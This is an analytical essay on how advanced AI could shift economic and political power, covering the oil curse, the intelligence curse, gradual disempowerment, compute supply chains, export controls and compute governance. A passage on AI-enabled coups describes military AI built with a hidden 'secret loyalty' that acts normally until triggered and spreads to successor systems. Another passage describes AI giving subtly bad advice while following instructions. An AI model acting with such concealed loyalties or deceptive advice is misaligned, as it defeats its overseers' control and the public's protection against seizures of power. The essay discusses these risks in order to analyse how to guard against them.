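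Poor countries get much richer in this scenario, but the rest of the world grows faster. The 5.4 billion people in the poor countries now produce about a fifth of world output. If their economies ended up five times smaller relative to everyone else's, their share would fall to about 5%. They could afford much more medicine, but would be less able to outbid richer countries for minerals or chips.

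The gap might not last. If AI gave only a temporary boost to growth, the poorer countries would still be speeding up after the leaders had slowed down, and would catch up. If growth in the leading economies stayed at 18%, the gap would stop widening once the poorer countries reached the same rate, but it wouldn't close. If growth kept accelerating, the gap would keep widening, as in Davidson's formula. Poorer countries could also grow faster than the leaders after the transition, but Latham-Proença thinks this would require growth to come mainly from ideas they could copy for free, rather than from machines they had to buy.

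## History: what rulers needed from people, and what new wealth did

Rulers have had to get resources from people, who could hide their wealth, move it abroad or refuse to pay. Growth models leave this out when they treat a country's output as if its government could simply use it. Rulers therefore depended on the people who supplied them, some of whom wanted something in return. This history is the starting point for several arguments that AI, by automating labour, would let rulers raise money and armies without having to ask anyone.

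### Taxes and parliaments

Charles I of England ruled without Parliament from 1629 until 1640, when he had to recall it because he needed money to fight the Scots. Its members used the chance to demand limits on his power. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued from cases like this that kings built administrations to tax their subjects because war cost more than their own estates could raise. The subjects resisted, and won representation, among other concessions, in exchange for paying. Rulers with other income had less need to bargain. The Spanish Habsburgs could pay for wars with American silver and bankers' loans, so they imposed less fiscal control on their provinces than they would otherwise have needed.

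But many rulers taxed without bargaining. French kings raised heavy taxes without calling the Estates General, the national assembly, between 1614 and 1789. Russian tsars got revenue and recruits from peasants through the landlords who controlled them. Tilly argued that rulers could rely on force where wealth consisted of land and peasants, but had to negotiate where merchants held it. In 1985 Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien made a similar point with a formal model in which owners who can move their wealth out of reach get more say over policy.

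The modern evidence is mixed too. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, cites a study of Jordan, where a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to more pressure for representation in the 1980s. He also cites John Waterbury, who found little sign that taxation in the Middle East had ever produced demands for accountability. Harsh taxes there caused rural revolts, but these didn't turn into pressure for democracy.

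Even where the bargain happened, it was mostly between rulers and people with property. Early parliaments represented landowners and merchants much more than the peasants who did most of the work. With advanced AI, governments would presumably still tax somebody. If most revenue came from a few AI companies, the history of taxation gives us reason to expect their owners, rather than citizens in general, to gain influence.

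Those owners might also be hard to tax. Wossnig points out that data centres and robots stay where they are, so the country that hosts them can tax them. Profits from AI itself are more mobile, because a foreign owner can charge a licence fee and record the profit abroad. In his simulation, a tax on robots is easy to collect but falls on the least profitable part of automation. Reaching the rest requires a tax on AI revenue or on the licence fee. By Bates and Lien's reasoning, an owner with such mobile profits would be very well placed to demand concessions.

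### Soldiers who can vote, and soldiers who can refuse

Rulers' need for soldiers may also have helped people win the vote. Britain introduced conscription in 1916, and in 1918 it gave the vote to almost all men over 21 and many women over 30, increasing the electorate from about 8 million to 21 million. The United States lowered the voting age to 18 in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Supporters argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote.

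Again, there are large exceptions. Prussia had conscription from 1814 but kept giving richer taxpayers more weight in elections until 1918. The Soviet Union raised one of the largest armies in history without holding free elections. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, when it had no conscription. And European governments that extended the vote in 1918 had just watched a revolution in Russia, so it is hard to tell whether they did so because they needed their people or feared them. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that fear mattered more. For AI, the distinction may not matter much, because automated soldiers and police could reduce both the need and the fear.

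Soldiers have also limited power by refusing to follow orders. In April 1961, French generals seized Algiers to stop their government from giving up Algeria. President de Gaulle appealed to the troops by radio, many conscripts refused to follow the generals, and the coup collapsed within days. In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh explains coups as a coordination problem. Most soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so each tries to guess what the others will do. A few battalions can therefore take a country if they convince everyone else that they have already won.

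Forethought's 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups argues that AI could remove this problem, because the people attempting the coup wouldn't need anyone else's cooperation. 80,000 Hours describes several ways this could happen. Designers might build military AI systems to obey a particular official instead of the law. Someone at an AI company might give the systems a *secret loyalty*, so that they behave normally until that person needs them, and the systems could pass this loyalty on to successors they help build. Or a group with much better hacking skills than everyone else might take over other people's systems.

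Mature democracies almost never have coups, according to 80,000 Hours, but that record comes from countries with human armies. A better reason to doubt that AI soldiers would lead to coups is that they could also be used to protect a constitution. If a government can build soldiers that reliably obey one person, it can also build soldiers that reliably refuse illegal orders, or that need approval from several officials before they fire on anyone. It would also have strong reason to stop a company from building a private army, as it does now.

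This objection shows that an automated coup is avoidable, but not that governments will avoid it. Testing whether software has a hidden loyalty is much harder than testing whether a tank's gun works. Nobody had planned the safeguard that worked in Algiers. With automated forces, somebody would have to design the safeguards and install them before the forces were large enough to matter, and a rushed arms race would be a bad time to do this.

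### States that live on oil

We can't observe a state funded by automated labour, so we look at states funded by oil instead. Political scientists call a country a *rentier state* if its government gets much of its revenue from a source like oil rather than from its own people's work. Oil has at times provided more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several of their neighbours.

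Ross suggests several reasons why oil wealth might make governments less democratic. A government with oil money can keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax may ask fewer questions about government spending. It can also buy support with jobs and favours, or pay for more police and soldiers. Finally, growth usually moves people into more educated and specialised work, which seems to encourage democracy, but oil can make a country richer without that change.

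He tested the general claim with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and compared the score with its exports of oil and other fuels as a share of GDP five years earlier. He accounted for each country's earlier score, income, Muslim population and membership in the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. A state as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria in 1995 lost about 1.5 points, and one equally dependent on other minerals lost about 2.1. Exports of food and other crops had no such effect, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and the money usually goes to private growers.

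Oil did more damage to democracy in poor countries. Suppose a country of 20 million people discovers a field that produces $10 billion of oil a year. If average income was $800 before the discovery, Ross's model predicts that the country's democracy score will fall by 0.93 points within five years. If average income was $8,000, the predicted fall is only 0.16 points. This fits with Norway and Britain, where oil did no obvious harm to democracy.

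### Why the oil studies disagree

Ross's result has an important weakness. His main test mostly compares different countries, which differ in many ways besides oil. He reported in a footnote that the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant when he compared each country with its own past, a method called *fixed effects*.

Imagine a desert monarchy that was authoritarian in 1900, found oil in 1940 and was still authoritarian in 2000. If we compare it with Denmark, it looks like evidence against oil. If we compare it with its own past, oil seems to have changed nothing, and whatever made it authoritarian in 1900 may explain the later years too. (It's also possible that it would have become democratic without the oil. Then the damage consists of a change that never happened, and the country's own record alone can't reveal it.)

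Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had made this mistake and covered too few years, so they assembled figures going back to 1800 and looked for changes within countries. They found that dependence on oil and minerals didn't promote dictatorship in the long run, and if anything did the opposite. *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, by O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, used several other methods for long time series and also found no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy and civil rights. In Latin America, oil may even have helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites Thad Dunning's findings that the region's oil-rich countries were more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that its dictatorships were more likely to democratise if they had oil.

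Andersen and Ross (2012) gave a good reply in *The Big Oil Change*, using Haber and Menaldo's own data. They concluded that there may well have been no curse before the 1970s, but that there had been a pronounced one since about 1980. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments there gained control of the industry and began to collect the money themselves. This gave a reason, independent of the result, to expect a change at about that time, which makes it less suspicious that the researchers split the data and found their result in only one half.

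Caselli and Tesei (2011), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, found that sudden gains from natural resources had no effect on politics in democracies but made autocracies more autocratic. The change was concentrated in moderately entrenched autocracies, because rulers who were already secure had little left to tighten. In a later version, *Resource windfalls, political regimes*, they explain the pattern with a model in which rulers decide how much opposition to permit and challengers decide whether to try to remove them.

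Given these results, oil money has probably helped autocrats stay in power since governments began to collect it directly. There is little evidence that it turns established democracies into dictatorships. The evidence also suggests that the amount of new wealth matters less than who receives it.

### Is AI like oil?

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue that AI will have the political effects of oil, but stronger. They say powerful organisations look after ordinary people because people bring in money through their work and taxes, and because they can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or rebelling. If AI systems do all the work, the first reason disappears, and governments will lose their incentive to pay for schools, health care and courts, just as rulers with an oil field have little need for educated workers.

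One suggestion is to watch where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. If taxes on AI companies reached similar shares, that would be a sign that the curse had begun.

We can check the comparison against Hazem Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, which requires that foreigners pay for the resource, that the money goes directly to the government, and that only a few people take part in producing it. An economy run by AI would clearly meet the last condition, but it might not meet the other two, because many of the customers would be at home and the money would go first to private companies. A government would depend on those companies until it taxed them or took them over, and only then could it become independent of everyone else.

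The comparison with oil states fits some countries much better than others. A state that owned or closely controlled its AI industry would resemble the oil states after 1980. A country that rented AI from abroad would be more like an oil producer before the 1970s, when foreigners collected most of the profit. Its people might lose their wages while their government gained little money to control them with.

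Oil also differs from automated labour in a more basic way, because an oil field is a fixed stock in a known place. Whoever controls the territory controls the oil, and can charge far more than it costs to extract because nobody else can make another field. The supply of automated labour can grow, since a competitor who sees high profits can buy chips and offer the same service. Competition could push the price down and pass much of the benefit to customers. Owners could keep charging high prices only if something limited competition, such as a shortage of chips or one company's large lead.

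But one part of the argument is also stronger because automated labour can grow. Oil runs out, or at least its owners expect demand to fall, so even autocrats have a reason to prepare their people for other work. Saudi Arabia has been trying to develop new industries for this reason. The Intelligence Curse points out that AI gives rulers no such reason, because it won't run out. An oil state also needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army, while AI could eventually do these jobs too.

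It is much less clear what would happen to ordinary people's standard of living. *Position* (2026), which argues for a tax on the units of text AI systems process, lists Saudi Arabia and Oman among oil states whose citizens mostly live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Oman. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog between Oman and Equatorial Guinea, when both had resource income of about $8,000 a year per person. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that some rulers faced a credible threat of revolt and spent money on their people to prevent it.

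Neither country became a democracy, but their living standards were very different. Drago and Laine don't expect revolts to protect people from the intelligence curse. A ruler who gives in to a threat can go back on the deal later, AI surveillance could detect most plots, and armed drones might defeat an uprising. They think democracy is probably necessary to break the curse, and cite a study of oil discoveries in which countries that were already fairly democratic escaped the usual decline.

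A democracy might be safer than the argument suggests. People don't have to be productive to vote, and pensioners have a lot of political influence without producing much. A government can tax AI companies by law, as it taxes other companies now, without relying on their kindness. But it is doubtful whether votes would still influence governments for generations after everyone stopped needing the voters. No democracy has tested this. Even in Norway, people still do the work, pay most of the taxes and serve in the army.

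*Position* recommends that governments pass its proposed tax soon, before they lose the incentive to use the money for citizens. The timing makes sense, but the tax alone wouldn't solve the problem, because revenue from AI could itself make a government independent of its people. The revenue would protect citizens only if they also kept control over how the government spent it.

### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

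*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that humanity as a whole could lose its influence without a coup or sudden takeover. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. States, for example, need citizens to pay taxes, provide security and run the legal system. As AI systems take over these roles, people would have less influence through explicit controls, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and less from being needed. Competition would push everyone to replace people with AI, because whoever kept using slower and more expensive human workers would fall behind.

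*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes its author calls very rough, accepts much of this but not the conclusion. If AI systems earned nothing for themselves, all income would go to the machines' owners, who could still decide what the economy produced, including its culture. The notes also question how the few dozen people running the leading states and companies would lose control if their AI systems did what they asked and told them the truth, since these people would see the danger coming and be few enough to make a deal.

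On this view, a small group probably keeps power and everyone else loses it. The author guesses that a scenario in which all humans lose power, despite having reliable AI, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems with the wrong goals. This seems like a strong objection, although a lot depends on what "reliable" means. An AI system could follow every instruction and still give its owner subtly bad advice about which instructions to give. On the question of concentration, though, both sides expect most people to lose influence, even if nobody plans it.

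Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the feedback loops all make the problem worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. Real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes change course. They can also react before the technology arrives, and Jedlička thinks that merely expecting very powerful AI could cause upheaval.

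This is a fair criticism of the scenarios, and it applies to the intelligence curse too. But taxation and conscription suggest a limit to it. Parliament could make demands in 1640 because the king couldn't fight without its money. People have the same kind of leverage if they resist AI while employers and armies still need them, but may not if they wait until after automation. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) treats it as a tail risk, meaning unlikely but very bad, that AI will concentrate the world economy and break democratic institutions.

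### Britain's lead and how it ended

The cases so far concern power within countries. Britain's industrial lead is the obvious case for studying power between countries, because Britain was the first to mechanise its industry on a large scale. The table shows rounded shares of world output, based on estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison.

| Year | Britain | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
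| 1820 | 5% | 4% | 2% |
| 1870 | 9% | 7% | 9% |
| 1913 | 8% | 9% | 19% |
| 1973 | 4% | 6% | 22% |

Britain's share of world output had fallen to about 3% by 2000. Its earlier lead was larger in manufacturing, where Paul Bairoch put its share at about 23% in 1880 and 14% in 1913. British output more than doubled between 1870 and 1913 even as its share fell, but American output grew about twice as fast.

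Davidson uses Britain's rise as a precedent for a country outgrowing the world, but the rest of the world later outgrew Britain. Still, Britain gained enormous power over others without producing half of world output. By 1913 its empire ruled roughly a quarter of the world's people. A modest share of output was enough because many of the places it conquered had much weaker armies and states.

Britain tried to keep its technology to itself. It banned skilled artisans from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843, but the technology spread anyway. Samuel Slater, a former apprentice in an English cotton mill, memorized the designs and sailed to America in 1789, where he soon helped build a successful mill in Rhode Island. Other countries hired British mechanics, smuggled machines and later bought them openly. AI methods might leak less, as Kokotajlo argued, but the bigger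 difference may be that Britain's rivals had decades to catch up.

But copying is only the first step. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that what matters most is how widely a country spreads a general-purpose technology, one with uses in almost every industry. Germany led the world in chemistry before the First World War, but the United States became the leading economic power. Although often behind in science, the United States trained large numbers of mechanical engineers and spread machine tools and standardised parts through many industries. Ding finds something similar in the late twentieth century, when Japan did very well in consumer electronics and memory chips but spread computing through its economy less widely than the United States did.

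If AI follows this pattern, being first to build the best model will matter less than having millions of firms that know how to use it. This would make it harder for one company to turn a lead in AI research into lasting power, since the gains would come from many other firms. But Ding's theory rests on a few cases, and population growth is a competing explanation for the American one. The population of the United States more than doubled between 1870 and 1913, so its share of world output would have risen even if its workers had used machines no better than anyone else's.

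AI might break this pattern. New technologies spread slowly in Ding's cases largely because countries had to train engineers to adapt them to each industry. If AI systems could do the engineers' work, a country could use them without first training a new generation of engineers. This would help latecomers as well as the leader, provided they could get enough compute to run the systems.

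## Compute: how scarce it is, for how long, and who holds it

A country that wants AI systems to do its engineers' work needs chips to run them, buildings to house the chips and electricity to power them. People can make more of all three, but some take much longer than others, and the slowest limits how fast computing capacity can grow.

### From a chip design to a working data centre

Companies like Nvidia and Google design AI chips but don't own chip factories, so they send their designs to a manufacturer, usually the Taiwanese company TSMC. The manufacturer uses ASML's machines to print billions of transistors onto silicon with light. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all of this memory. A packaging plant then joins the processor and the memory so closely that they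 work almost as a single chip. Somebody then installs thousands of these chips in a data centre, which can use as much electricity as a city.

| Link | Rough time to add capacity |
|---|---|
| New chip design | two to three years, though generations overlap |
| Chip factory | two to five years |
| Memory factory | two to three years, or less to convert existing lines |
| Packaging plant | one to two years |
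| Data centre building | a few months to three years |
| Installing delivered chips | weeks to three months |
| Connection to the grid | two to ten years |
| Long power line or nuclear plant | about a decade |

Most of these times are rough norms from past projects, and individual cases vary a lot. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in 2020 and began volume production there at the end of 2024. xAI says it built its first Colossus data centre in 122 days, but it started with an empty factory. The installation time comes from CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave took about three months to put delivered chips to work in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year.

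### How much compute there is

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Between 12 and 16 million of these were probably running, depending on the delay between sale and use. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Growth has recently slowed, to 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026 according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At that rate, the total would have reached the equivalent of about 32 million H100s by mid-2026.

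The 4.6 in Li's title instead measures how many requests the world's chips could serve at once when running AI agents, which carry out long tasks and have to keep a lot of text in memory. This depends more on how fast a chip can move data than on how fast it does arithmetic. A Russian summary of the estimate, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's computing power but 73% of its capacity to run agents. An owner's share of computing power may therefore be much larger or smaller than their share of the capacity to run agents. These capacities are theoretical, and in a test with one model, a Blackwell chip achieved about half of what the calculation predicted.

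A few sites hold a noticeable share of all AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s, and xAI's two Colossus sites in Memphis had about 550,000. xAI plans to expand the second Colossus site to 1.4 million, which would equal 7% of all the AI compute sold by the end of 2025.

Spending is still accelerating. According to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026), Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft made $230 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier. Analysts expect them to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027.

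### What held supply back in 2026

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the supply of AI output with demand, measured in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. At the end of 2025, Nvidia's Blackwell chips could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens a second, with the low figure for tasks involving very long texts. Demand at current prices was between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. These ranges overlap too much to show whether there was already a shortage. The growth rates are more informative, since supply is growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about 10-fold.

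If both trends continued for another year, demand would nearly triple relative to supply. Prices would rise until some users gave up or switched to smaller models. Epoch AI expects this, though it thinks small models are improving quickly enough that ordinary users won't get worse AI than they have now. They would still fall behind anyone who could pay for the best models.

Memory is one cause of the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of AI chip component costs in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Higher prices may not explain all of the rise in memory's share, because newer chips also carry more memory. Memory makers can switch production from ordinary memory to the kind AI needs, but this makes phones and laptops more expensive.

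In *The State of the AI Market in Wartime*, Heffernan (2026) thinks the main limit on compute has moved again, from memory and packaging to electricity, transformers and grid connections. This is market commentary, but other evidence points the same way. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) reports that Ireland's energy regulator has changed its rules for connecting data centres because their demand is growing so fast, and that new housing in parts of London has been delayed where it competes with data centres for grid capacity. In Chile, a court required the assessment of one data centre to include its effects on the climate.

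Voters have some control over this part of the chain, because a town may be able to block data centres nearby even though it can't stop TSMC from making chips. Understanding AI reports that many candidates campaigned against data centres in the American elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. Marciniak points out that the companies have leverage too. A few buyers can be big enough to change the plans for a whole grid, and they can move their projects to another town if they don't like the terms.

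### When growth would have to slow

Companies can build more factories and power stations, so none of these shortages has to last more than a few years. Money may run out first. Epoch AI puts total investment in AI in 2026 at close to $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. If it kept growing by 70% a year, as the largest companies' spending did in 2025, it would reach about $14 trillion in five years, or 13% of today's world output. Nobody could sustain that unless AI made the economy grow much faster. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle already invest more than their operations bring in.

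We can make a similar estimate for electricity. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used 1.9 gigawatts to run the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI. At the same efficiency, all 20 million H100 equivalents would need about 22 gigawatts. The world generates about 3,500 gigawatts on average, or 160 times as much. Suppose that compute grows 2.5-fold a year and its energy efficiency improves 1.34-fold a year, the rate Heffernan cites for AI supercomputers in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. The power needed would then grow about 1.9-fold a year, and AI would use as much electricity as the world now generates in about eight years. People would build more power stations, but the world's electricity supply has never grown nearly that fast.

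Both limits will become less severe if chips keep improving. The slowdown that Thompson and colleagues describe in ordinary microprocessors also affected performance per dollar, which rose by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004 but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. AI chips haven't slowed in this way yet. Heffernan cites an Epoch AI estimate that their performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year since 2023.

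But some of that progress can't be repeated. Chip designers have gained a lot by using less precise numbers, going from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4. Each halving roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can perform, but only two more are possible, to 2 bits and then to 1. The jump to Blackwell was also unusually large. By Epoch AI's measure of agent capacity, the best Blackwell chip does eight times as much as its predecessor, the H200, while the next generation will add a factor of about 2.2.

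Even if chips stopped improving, compute could keep growing as long as people bought more of them each year. In 2025, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicted that compute would grow 2.25-fold a year, with chips improving 1.35-fold and their number growing 1.65-fold. The increase in number alone would raise compute by 65% a year, though at a steeply rising cost.

The ultimate physical limits are much further away. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat. An H100 uses about 3.5 × 10^-13 joules for an 8-bit operation. Even if each such operation had to erase a thousand bits, a perfect chip could be about 100,000 times as efficient as an H100. Reaching that would take 40 years at 1.34-fold a year, but today's kind of transistor will probably stop improving long before then.

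Limits on money and electricity are therefore likely to slow the growth of compute long before the limits of physics do. The present growth rate probably can't last much beyond ten years unless AI transforms the economy that pays for it.

### Who owns the chips

Stead and Hobbs give three figures to show how concentrated AI hardware is: Nvidia has 83% of the market for AI chips, TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two thirds of the world's AI compute. All three figures need qualification, and the last is probably wrong.

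The Nvidia figure is the company's share of spending on AI chips in the first quarter of 2026. Its share of computing power is probably smaller. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's own chips (TPUs) provided the equivalent of almost 4 million H100s at the end of 2025. That is about a fifth of the world total, which leaves at most four fifths for Nvidia, Amazon, AMD and Huawei together. Measuring by spending raises Nvidia's share because its customers pay its large profit margin, while Google pays only its suppliers.

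The figure for TSMC resembles one from a 2021 study for the American chip industry, which found that Taiwan had 92% of the world's capacity to make the most advanced processors in 2019. The study measured Taiwan's share rather than TSMC's. This difference matters more now that TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona, because the company could keep its share while Taiwan's fell. The 92% figure doesn't include memory chips.

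Two thirds appears to be the share of AI compute held by five companies, not three. Epoch AI used that fraction for Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together, and more precisely estimates that their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. An article on longform.social cites Epoch AI's figures of just under 3.5 million H100s for Microsoft and about 2.5 million for Amazon. With Google's 5 million, the three companies had about 11 million out of 20 million, or 55%. CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300* also puts their share above half, but that is a share of the capacity of large data centres in general, most of which don't run AI.

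Three companies that compete with each other share the 55%, whereas a single company with that much of the market would still be very powerful.

AI developers don't always own the compute they use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of theirs and rent the rest mainly from companies that also develop AI. These companies could refuse to renew a contract, or keep the newest chips for their own models. Marciniak calls such control *private governance*, because a company's contract terms can work like laws for customers who have nowhere else to go. He thinks the danger is greatest when the service is essential, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and customers have no effective way to appeal them.

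So far, the companies that rent out compute have mostly been interested in the income. In 2026 xAI agreed to let Anthropic, a direct competitor, use all of its first Colossus data centre and part of the second. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for this. xAI could have kept the chips to train its own models, but it seems to have decided that the money was worth more.

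### Growing 29-fold and falling behind

Suppose five companies each hold 20% of the world's compute. Over the next four years, the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year and one company's share rises to 40%, while the other four divide the rest equally.

| | Start | After four years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| World total | 100 | 3,906 | 39-fold |
| Leader | 20 | 1,563 | 78-fold |
| Each rival | 20 | 586 | 29-fold |

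Each rival can now run 29 times as many copies of the same AI system as before. If it wants to search for new medicines or answer its customers' questions, it is far better off, even without better software.

But the rival once had as much compute as the leader, and now it has only three eighths as much. A training run that takes the leader three months takes the rival eight. If both want the same grid connection, the leader can afford to bid much more. The leader had the rival's current 586 units about 11 months ago, a little over three years in. This gap opened without spectacular growth by the leader, which tripled its compute each year while the rivals multiplied theirs by 2.3.

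If the rivals work together, they can still use more compute than the leader. The ratio of their combined compute to the leader's falls from 4 at the start to 1.5 at the end. They would no longer have the larger share if the leader's passed 50%.

However, a company's share of compute can't keep doubling. A company with 40% of the world's compute can increase its share at most 2.5 times, and only by taking all of it. Epoch AI points out that once Anthropic and OpenAI use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. For them to keep quadrupling their compute every year, total investment in AI would then have to more than double each year.

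### Why growth can strengthen a narrow link

Suppose that every AI chip needs one processor, one unit of memory and one unit of packaging. If the world can make 200 processors and 200 units of memory but only 100 units of packaging, it gets 100 chips, and the packaging companies decide who receives them. If all three capacities double every year, there will be 800 chips after three years, but packaging will still be the scarcest part, so the packaging companies will still decide who receives the chips.

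A link doesn't have to be expensive to have this effect. Processors make up only about 13–14% of the cost of AI chip components, by Epoch AI's estimate, but the other components are useless without them.

Growth also makes it worse to be cut off. If a country has 20 of the world's 100 units of compute and its suppliers stop selling to it, it keeps its 20% share as long as nobody else is growing. If everyone else's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, its share falls to 9% after one year, 4% after two and less than 1% after four, although it still has every chip it started with. A supplier can therefore do much more harm by threatening to stop sales in a fast-growing industry than in a stagnant one.

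The threat works until the customer can find or build another source. Based on the table of expansion times, that might take a year or two for packaging and five years for a chip factory. It could take much longer for ASML's most advanced machines. A supplier that uses its power also gives customers a reason to start building at once.

Most of these companies also depend on each other. TSMC can't make advanced chips without ASML, and would lose much of its income without Nvidia. Countries have similar leverage over one another. In October 2025 China announced strict controls on exports of rare earths, which many high-tech industries need, and suspended them within weeks as part of a truce with the United States.

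### Export controls on China

The United States has used chokepoints in the chip supply chain against China since October 2022, when it banned sales of the best AI chips and of the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for the Chinese market, which made up about 15% of Nvidia's sales while they were legal, according to Epoch AI. The US government banned the first versions in 2023 and restricted the next one, the H20, in April 2025.

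The policy has since become more selective. In December 2025, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue, and in April 2026 Nvidia was preparing to export it. The H200 is better than the H20, but the best Blackwell chip has eight times the H200's capacity to run AI agents. In effect, the United States is trying to earn money from chip sales and discourage Chinese alternatives without letting China catch up.

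Enforcement of American chip restrictions is imperfect. Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips into China in 2024. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) describes accusations that the Chinese company Moonshot trained AI partly on restricted American chips in countries like Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

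Even so, the gap is very large. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, equivalent to about a million H100s, and their share had been falling. That figure excludes smuggled chips, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could supply the millions needed to close most of the gap.

We can't credit the controls with all of this. Heffernan reports projections that the five large American companies would invest about $764 billion in 2026, while four large Chinese ones would invest about $102 billion, or 12% of the combined total. On those budgets, China would have had much less compute even if it could buy any chip it liked. But its share of compute is less than half its share of this spending, which is roughly what one would expect if the controls were also forcing it to use worse chips. (The comparison is loose, because the spending is for a later year and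 covers more than chips.)

The controls have cost the United States less than they might have because, while chips are scarce, Nvidia can sell elsewhere most of what it would have sold to China. If supply caught up with demand, every chip it couldn't sell in China would be a lost sale, and Nvidia would presumably object to the policy more strongly.

US export controls on AI chips have encouraged China to develop its own. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. If Huawei and its suppliers learn to make good chips in large numbers, the United States will lose the power these controls give it over China. That may take years, since China can't buy ASML's best chipmaking machines.

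A large lead in compute doesn't give an equally large lead in AI. Heffernan cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, which estimated that a roughly 16-fold advantage in training compute should put American AI about 13 months ahead. The analysis also estimated that Chinese companies had made up about half of that lead by training on the output of American models.

### Tracking compute, and who does the tracking

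Chips are physical objects, so a government can control them in ways that don't work for data or methods. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases a general case for regulating AI on this fact. Large data centres are easy to detect because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of power. A government can keep someone from getting a chip much more easily than it can keep them from getting a file. Compute is also easy to measure, and because a few companies dominate several steps of chip production, a regulator has few places to watch.

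They argued that policymakers could use compute to see who is developing which AI systems, to direct resources towards beneficial uses, and to enforce rules. Their examples included an international registry of AI chips, reports from cloud companies about large training runs, and hardware that limits how many chips can work together. They disagreed among themselves about which of these would be desirable.

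A regulator with access to company records can measure compute more easily than outsiders can. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind used the equivalent of 1.6 million H100s at the end of 2025, but thinks the true figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. That is precise enough to distinguish a leading company from a small one, but not to rank the leading companies.

Sastry and colleagues also warned that controlling compute could itself concentrate power. An agency that can locate and switch off every chip has the kind of control over others that it is supposed to keep companies from getting. They recommended exempting small amounts of compute, protecting privacy, using such controls only for risks that have to be stopped in advance, reviewing the controls periodically and adding legal safeguards. They also proposed *multiparty control*, which would require several parties to approve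 a risky training run. This could stop a single regulator from approving its friends' projects and blocking everyone else's, although the parties might still collude.

Since then, governments have mostly used compute to decide which developers have to follow special rules. The European Union has imposed extra duties since August 2025 on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. California passed a law the next month with a threshold of 10^26. The United States had a federal reporting requirement at 10^26, but Trump cancelled it in January 2025.

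The most ambitious attempt to allocate compute came in the same month, when the Biden administration, in its last days, issued a rule limiting how many advanced AI chips most countries could import, including many that were friendly to the United States. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The rule would have let the US government decide how much AI compute most of the world could buy from American companies. The affected countries had no vote on whether to adopt the rule or drop it.

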